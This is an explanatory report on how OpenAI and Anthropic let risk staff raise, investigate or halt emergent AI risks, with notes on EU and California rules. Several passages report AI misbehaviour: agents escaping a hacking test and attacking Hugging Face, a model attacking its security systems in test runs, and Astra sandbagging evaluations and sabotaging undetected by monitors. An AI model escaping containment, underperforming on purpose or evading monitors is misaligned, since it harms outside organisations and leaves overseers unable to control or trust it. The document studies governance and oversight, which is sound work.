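In the first step, a tester who thinks a model behaved strangely during an evaluation can put that in the report, even if no test measures the behaviour, and the advisory group can respond by ordering a deep dive. This is a better route for an emergent risk than the framework's formal criteria for adding a new category, but it is open mainly to people who work on the report.

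The advisory group has little independence from the person it advises. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decline to reappoint anyone. The chair settles any disagreement within the group. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A member who wants to delay a release for two weeks because of an unexplained result has to argue against both that instruction and the launch date.

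Other rules make it harder for leaders to ignore the group quietly. OpenAI has to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, without highly sensitive details, so they can find out if leaders have overridden a warning. The company also promises to publish its reasons for releasing major models, but it does not specifically require leaders to explain why they rejected the group's advice.

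### What the board's committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 with less independence than it has now. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four leaders and that it would make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed.

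The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and Delaware's attorney general set conditions for not objecting. Under those conditions, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee therefore doesn't need a test result or a listed category of risk before it acts, so this is the OpenAI formal power best suited to an emergent risk.

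The committee still has to learn of the problem. The framework gives it "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports from the company's leaders, so most of what it knows is likely to come from the people whose decisions it reviews. The Delaware conditions also refer to releases, so a danger that appears during training or internal testing, before anyone proposes a release, seems to fall under the board's more general power to order a different course.

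### How the rules changed after 2023

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The 2025 version removed the low and medium levels and bases its thresholds on what a model can do. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The advisory group assesses whether they do, and the chief executive accepts or rejects its assessment.

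The newer version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Product managers would probably argue for lower requirements in this situation anyway, and the policy restricts that argument while making it an official part of the decision.

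In 2025 OpenAI gave safety drills less priority, preferring continuous red teaming, which finds faults in models and their safeguards. Drills can find faults in the organisation, such as a manager nobody can reach at night or two departments that each expect the other to stop a run. They are a good way to test procedures like the emergency one OpenAI adopted in August 2026, which depends on three groups of staff responding within half an hour.

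### The reorganisation of 2026

OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the head would lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, covering misuse, cybersecurity and other risks. In February 2026 the company gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. One senior person was now in charge of all this work, but the framework gave the post no power to stop a release.

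The reporting line above that post changed in July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him in the interim.

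Glaese became responsible for both research and the people who assess its dangers. An executive with authority over researchers can pause their work without first persuading another department. But if safety staff and researchers disagree and Glaese settles the matter herself, the chief executive and the board may never hear about the dispute. Banks that let their risk officers report to the board were trying to avoid this.

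In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly saw the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

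OpenAI rejected this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

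The two accounts largely agree that senior people, each responsible for a subject, do the work. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, and the answer depends on facts that neither side has published. A team would normally have a shared budget, regular meetings about the whole range of risks, and somebody below the head of safety whose main job is to coordinate the work on different risks. OpenAI's denial is right in substance if it kept those things, but the newspaper's description is closer to the truth if it kept only the team's name.

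It is also unclear what happened to the head of Preparedness post, which Scandinaro took in February. OpenAI's reply to The Next Web named Jain and referred to subject leaders, but did not mention a head of Preparedness. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written in May, lists the head of Preparedness among the few people who can propose changes to it. If the post is now empty or gone, staff who identify a risk that the framework leaves out have one fewer person who could propose adding it.

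### Risks that cross subjects

The three subjects in OpenAI's statement are the three categories that its framework tracks. Dividing the work this way helps because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes different knowledge from testing whether it can break into a server, and a specialist leader can recruit the right people and recognise a poor test. The division is also unlikely to weaken the response to a risk that already has a test and a threshold. OpenAI reached its first finding about Astra's hacking ability in early August, about a week after the reported disbanding.

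Emergent risks are harder to divide among leaders because they often come from a combination of capabilities. In the framework's own example, a model that can hack and can also pursue a long task without direction might bypass the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI uses to control it. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. The cybersecurity leader covers hacking, but long-range autonomy is one of five research categories, along with sandbagging and undermining safeguards, and OpenAI did not say in its statement who leads on those.

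The three tracked categories can form three pairs. Adding the five research categories makes eight categories and 28 pairs. Most of these pairs will never cause trouble, but someone needs the time and authority to work out which ones might. A category leader whose performance depends on one set of tests has less reason to do this work.

The framework does cover some known combinations. If a model reaches the High or Critical level in any tracked category, staff must also report on safeguards against the model misbehaving, and those safeguards must work even if the model is able to undermine them. The advisory group sees reports on all the subjects, but it relies mostly on what others send, so it may miss a pattern that each specialist considers too minor to report.

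The Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026 is a good example of a risk that spans several specialties. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had the skill to attack (a concern for specialists in cyber capabilities), they were willing to go beyond their assigned task (alignment), and the environment did not contain them (computer security).

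OpenAI's testing method can add to this danger. Its framework requires evaluators to use versions of its models that rarely refuse requests, so that they can measure what a determined attacker might get out of the model. Testing these versions becomes more dangerous as models get better at hacking, which an evaluator focused only on measuring capability could easily overlook. OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident.

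The division by subject is not to blame for the incident, which happened weeks before the reported disbanding, when by all accounts OpenAI still had a Preparedness team. A single team can also overlook a combination, particularly if computer security belongs to another department. But such a team can give someone a clear duty to look for combinations. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August, that duty seems to fall to Jain. Her predecessor's job also included alignment and the reward systems used in training, so Jain may have little time for it.

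### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

News reports in August said OpenAI was halting or slowing work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report of 10 August, said only that OpenAI had halted some "internal activities".

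The cautious version is closer to the company's statement of 7 August, in which OpenAI said it was pausing activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Other work on the model could continue. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused other work, partly for other reasons.

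| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Model use in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | To strengthen research environments and monitoring | After two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | A possible Critical rating | As each activity met the requirements; many were still paused on 18 August |
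| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence of safe behaviour | 28 August |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. It also reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but on 18 August OpenAI was still saying only that the model might present one. OpenAI made that determination on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

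The report of a halt over a Critical rating is partly right. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra because it could not rule out that level, but it never stopped all work on the model. It attributes the two-week training pause to the need to secure its research systems after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI did not name the person or body that decided in any of its statements. On 7 August it attributed its conclusion about Astra only to "we", and neither that statement nor those of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's committee. If OpenAI followed its framework, the advisory group assessed the evidence and Altman or a delegate made the decision. The company says the new security work brought "great cost and delays", so the pause is strong evidence that its leaders will accept an expensive delay. It is unknown whether risk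 staff could have imposed the same delay on unwilling leaders.

### Whether the company followed its framework

On a strict reading of the framework's rule to halt development at the Critical level, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. The company had written in May that, as a precaution, it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

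OpenAI can reasonably reply that it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and that it announced stricter controls on the same day as its doubts. The halt lasts only until the company has specified the safeguards, so a quick decision about the new standard could end it within hours. The framework separately requires adequate safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model, which gives OpenAI a reason to pause any activity that lacks them.

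OpenAI had not published a standard for the Critical level before Astra reached it. The 2025 framework describes security controls for High models, and the company had expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI was still describing a revised framework as future work, and its announcements of the Critical rating and the release do not mention a new version. The company therefore had to decide what would end the pause while its largest training run was waiting. Unlike Silicon Valley Bank's risk department, OpenAI responded to an unwelcome result by tightening its rules, but outsiders still could not compare the final decision with a standard set in advance.

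### The thirty-minute rule and the cost of monitoring

One of the August changes gives staff something close to stop authority. OpenAI now has automated systems that monitor its models' internal activity, reasoning and actions during training and testing. If these systems detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

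Under the rule, an unresolved doubt leads to a pause, which reverses the burden of proof that the Columbia engineers faced. It is also a rare case of OpenAI stating in advance how long staff have to investigate before they act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the flagged process is halted immediately after the 30 minutes. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, since the teams are only "expected" to pause it. The company does not say what happens if the research team disagrees with the other two.

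OpenAI aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes of its systems detecting the activity. The investigation can take another 30 minutes, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour, which is a long time for software that can attack other computers. The rule also begins with an automated alarm, and a researcher who notices something the monitors do not detect has no comparable right to a pause. The rule therefore does less for risks that nobody has anticipated.

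The monitors also have limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, acknowledged that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI had seen this mainly in tests that asked for such behaviour, and it found Astra better behaved overall. Even so, the finding links hacking ability to the undermining of safeguards, and a cyber test alone would not have revealed it.

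Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. The Superalignment promise was also 20%, but of a different base. If the monitored activity took up 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use another 6%. eWeek's description of a fifth of a computing cluster devoted to policing models would be right only if the cluster did nothing but monitored work.

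This arrangement has an advantage over the 2023 promise because safety staff do not have to request computing power each time. OpenAI requires monitoring when its more capable models use tools in training and testing, so the computing power for monitoring grows with that work. However, this computing power is set aside for monitoring. Superalignment researchers had wanted computing power to study open questions, and an employee with a new worry needs it for the same purpose today. OpenAI did move safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, so that those researchers would wait less than others.

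### Restart, release and outside checks

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. OpenAI supported the decision with tests based on the Hugging Face incident. Researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried.

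After the first accident, an organisation should turn an emergent risk into a test that the next model has to pass, as OpenAI did. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, which matters because the Hugging Face attack happened before any release. The company has not said who can override a failed result.

Outsiders may learn more about how these decisions work in practice. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workplace on site and discussions with employees. Assessors could use those discussions to find out who ordered the August pauses, whether anyone had asked for them earlier, and who now looks for risks that fall between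 the three subjects.

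## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve major decisions about risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a risky model, with advice from a group that cannot order a halt. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also receives reports from staff who think the company has broken its own safety policy. Two of Anthropic's founders have held the post alongside senior technical jobs.

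### What the officer approves

The post is set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version in December. It gives the officer six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, using the company's risk assessments
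- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets sufficient resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of noncompliance
- making judgement calls about what the policy means

The officer's main joint decision with the chief executive is on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer receive the draft with these comments and decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment should follow.

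Since the chief executive and the officer must both approve, the officer appears able to stop a model by withholding approval. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. It also leaves out who appoints the officer, whom the officer reports to and who can remove them. If the chief executive can replace the officer, a refusal may delay a model only until the replacement arrives.

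The board might not hear about such a dispute. Anthropic promises to send the board the Risk Report, the staff comments and the decision after the two executives approve the report. Those papers need not include an objection that the officer raised and later dropped, whereas NASA's formal dissent procedure would record the objection in writing.

### Combining the post with another senior job

In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, then its chief technology officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Both are co-founders. The 2026 policy does not name the current officer.

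Each man also held another senior job, so neither was an executive risk officer in the usual sense. A chief science officer who delays a model may be delaying their own researchers' work. The workload is also heavy for a second job. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 Risk Report alone ran to 186 pages.

A senior scientist does have advantages in the post. Unlike NASA's shuttle safety staff, a chief science officer is probably at least as well informed as the people under review. The officer may also be able to move researchers onto an urgent question without asking another department. A founder probably has less to fear from the chief executive than an outside hire would, but founders also have a large personal stake in the company's success.

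The second job therefore probably helps most when the officer is finding out whether a risk is real, and does the most harm when the officer must decide whether to delay a model. A full-time deputy with direct access to the board could reduce the conflict without losing the officer's technical knowledge.

The officer would face another conflict even with no other job, because the same person oversees compliance with the policy, interprets it and proposes changes to it. In 2024 Anthropic reported several small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The company then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well have been right, but when an organisation responds to a missed requirement by relaxing it, someone who did not help write the new version should check the reasoning.

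### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, to help keep the company to its public mission, partly by choosing directors. The policy gives the board and the Trust these powers:

| Decision or information | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after approval | Receives it after approval |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing | Must approve | Must approve |
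| Change to the policy | Must approve | Must be consulted |
| External review of a Risk Report | Is consulted on the reviewers | Can request a review and must approve the reviewers |
| Reports of noncompliance | Receives quarterly updates | No stated role |

The second row concerns "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. An executive under commercial pressure can nearly always make this argument, so it makes sense to require approval from people further from the product. OpenAI's provision for responding to less careful competitors does not require board approval. Anthropic's rule applies only when marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, and somebody has to judge whether it does.

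The policy gives the Trust no power to halt an ordinary release, and the Trust's influence over the directors may also be limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He concluded that the founders would largely run the company through a special class of share and could, together with employees, overrule the Trust, which would take control only after enough founders had left. Until then, an officer who is also a founder belongs to the group that the Trust is supposed to check.

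### How version 3 changed the commitment to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions specified the safeguards required for each level of dangerous capability. If a model's abilities outpaced the company's safety controls, Anthropic had to pause or delay training more advanced models.

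Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes detailed logs of AI development, ambitious security research and tests of its models' behaviour, but no promise to stop if that argument fails.

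The company attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

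Two promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise would apply if competitors were close and some of them lacked strong safety measures. Both promises also depend on evidence about unreleased models, which competitors have good reason to keep secret. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances.

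Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic believe it broke its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity defended the policy change. The insider argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But the insider accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

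The criticism continued in October, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of unilateral commitments to slow or stop among his objections to Anthropic's conduct. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying an earlier model called Mythos.

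Under the old policy, an officer who found a required safeguard missing could point to a commitment to pause. Now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits. This weakens the officer's position less for emergent risks, because the old list of thresholds did not cover them. A Risk Report has to assess the overall level of risk, and an unfamiliar danger fits more easily into that assessment than into a list of thresholds.

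### The release of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's decision to release Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 depended on one of the policy's hardest judgements, whether AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically. The threshold is a doubling in the rate at which AI improves, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change and likely to increase it further. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

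METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomous work by February, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge what the models could do. Staff impressions largely replaced measurements, unlike in OpenAI's GPT-4o decision. This helps when nobody can yet measure a risk, but 16 people who work for the developer are a small and not very independent group.

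In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR reviewed the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. It considered it plausible that AI had passed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

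The system card for Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and safety, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, the company told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

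Both statements can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about a trend. Acting on forecasts is also sensible, because by the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had failed to recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses this threshold. That label makes external review compulsory for a heavily redacted Risk Report, and both promises to delay depend on the label. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, it is unclear which of these rules apply. The officer decides such questions, and the decision could affect the release of models from the officer's own department.

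These documents cover METR's disagreement with Anthropic in much more detail than any disagreement inside the company. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish staff comments on a Risk Report or to disclose whether the officer and the chief executive disagreed. Zinner found no announcement outside the prospectus that Anthropic had met the threshold. The prospectus did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expected from them, or when. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which may be why the determination appeared there first.

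Staff may use a model well before the public does, but decisions about internal use get less outside attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misaligned behaviour or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Employees could therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders learned why the company considered it safe enough.

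On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. The pause shows that Anthropic can still hold models back after dropping its general commitment to do so. However, it is narrower than the old commitment because Anthropic can halt general release without stopping training or internal use.

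Amodei made the announcement himself in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down, and he describes Anthropic's own steps as voluntary. The pause is therefore good evidence that the chief executive will accept a delay he believes in, but an officer's power matters most when the chief executive does not want a delay.

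### How staff report a breach of the policy

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy can report it as follows:

1. The employee submits a report, anonymously if they wish. They can send it to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If it concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.
2. Anthropic investigates promptly and records the report and its findings.
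3. If the investigation confirms the report, the company takes corrective action in proportion to the problem.
4. The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those that the company could not confirm.
5. If a confirmed report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic tells the board promptly and may also tell the public.

The reporting route that bypasses the officer is particularly important because the officer oversees the work that most reports would criticise. The quarterly updates are also useful because several vague reports about the same system may together reveal a problem that no single investigation could confirm, provided that the board sees enough detail to connect them.

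Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who make reports, though a similar promise at Boeing did not reassure everyone. The policy does not commit Anthropic to telling the employee what the investigation found, a weakness Boeing's system also had.

A separate document on noncompliance and retaliation contains more detail. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This suits an employee who has noticed something odd but is not ready to accuse anyone. AIWI, which supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, examined an earlier version of the document. It found that staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service, and that research partners and organisations testing the models seemed to be able to use it too. The document was not a complete whistleblowing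 policy, because Anthropic handled other misconduct and violations of law under policies it had not then published.

Employees can also take a concern outside the company. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid someone to criticise a company, in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must allow the person to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The promise does not cover confidentiality, so a former employee could say that a model seemed unsafe but might still face legal trouble for publishing internal test results as evidence.

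### A risk that the policy does not list

The policy sets thresholds for four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. It has no separate threshold for hacking, which OpenAI tracks.

An emergent risk can still arise inside a listed category. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons misuse did not run on the platforms where contractors chatted with its models and rated the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. To notice the danger, someone had to know what the setting did and that a large outside workforce was using it. The missing logs removed the most obvious clue.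 Anthropic itself disclosed the failure in the August Risk Report. An employee who had spotted it earlier could have used the noncompliance procedure, because Anthropic commits in the policy to maintaining those filters.

That procedure, like OpenAI's, is less useful for a danger that the policy omits. Version 3 may have narrowed the procedure further. When the company turns a firm requirement into a goal, missing the goal is no longer clearly a violation that staff can report.

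Commenting on a Risk Report is a better route. Anthropic must explain in each report how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, so an employee can object that the choice is too narrow. The comments go to the officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust without depending on each manager to pass them on, and the employee does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. The officer can then propose adding the risk to the policy.

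Reports may be six months apart, however, which is too long to wait with a concern about next week's release. Access to information has also narrowed. Since July, Anthropic has had to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, whereas it previously shared it with all staff who had regular clearance. The others get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but an employee who sees only the redacted version may lack a detail they need to recognise that an odd observation is alarming.

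The officer could help most at the investigating step, where an employee needs time and computing power to test a hunch. The officer's duty to ensure the policy has sufficient resources might cover such requests, and an officer who also leads research could probably arrange them within a day. But the policy sets aside no budget for these requests and gives staff no appeal if the officer refuses, so the employee depends on one busy executive's judgement.

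## Legal duties to resource and protect risk staff in the EU and California

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the policies their risk staff rely on, and both have since relaxed parts of them. Companies have less control over public rules. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving risk staff adequate people, money, information and computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) protects some of these staff from retaliation, but neither it nor the Code gives employees stop authority.

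### Roles that the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose a systemic risk, which means possible large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter describing one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign it commit to assigning four responsibilities:

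| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Assessing risks and checking how the owners manage them | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
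| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The arrangement is the three lines model with a board committee above it. A company that follows all of it counts as having met the commitment, but companies can instead choose another arrangement that suits their structure. Smaller companies can assign oversight to a single director.

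The executive in charge of support and monitoring is an executive risk officer. A chief science officer who also serves as Responsible Scaling Officer, as Anthropic's did, would not qualify. Nor would the vice-president of research and safety to whom OpenAI's safety teams have reported since July 2026. Each company could have given the role to someone else or could defend a different arrangement, so neither fact proves a breach.

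### Resources and risk culture

Signatories' leaders must oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power to the people who hold these responsibilities. The amounts must be "appropriate" for the systemic risks from the company's models, but the Code sets no minimum.

The Code usefully lists computing power separately. OpenAI's Superalignment team had researchers and a public promise of computing power, but OpenAI still turned down its requests for chips. A company that hired many evaluators but gave them too few chips would struggle to argue that it had met this commitment. The resources are for people with assigned responsibilities, so a product engineer who notices something odd has no claim to them and must first interest the risk staff.

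Signatories also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code gives examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders clearly explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Risk assessors have enough independence, and suitable incentives, to give an unbiased view.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know how to report a concern and feel comfortable doing so.
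- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The items on surveys and reporting channels concern results, so a company could not satisfy them just by opening an online portal. The expert panel at Boeing had trouble finding evidence of such results. But all seven items are only examples, so a company can point to some and leave out others. Although one item covers retaliation, the Code gives employees no right to sue, so an employee who loses her job after speaking to a regulator would need a whistleblower law to challenge the dismissal.

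### The Code's legal weight

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that companies may show they comply with the AI Act in other appropriate ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

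The EU AI Act's duties include evaluating models and assessing and reducing systemic risk, but the Act does not set a budget for risk staff. If a signatory to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gave its evaluators too little computing power, the regulator would probably have to argue that the company's risk assessment was inadequate as a result.

The regulator is the AI Office, part of the Commission. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

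The AI Office's power to demand documents may matter more for risk staff. Signatories commit to keeping track of their key decisions about systemic risk so that they can show the office how they followed the Code. The office could therefore ask why leaders refused a request for an investigation, provided the company considered the refusal a key decision and recorded it.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

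The EU AI Office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff days before the office's new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that on 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The office has also opened a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

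In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents that summer in which their models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since. To answer the last question, a company would almost certainly have to describe some of its risk staff's work, but the Commission has not said that it asked about the number of these staff or their budgets.

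Unnamed people told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

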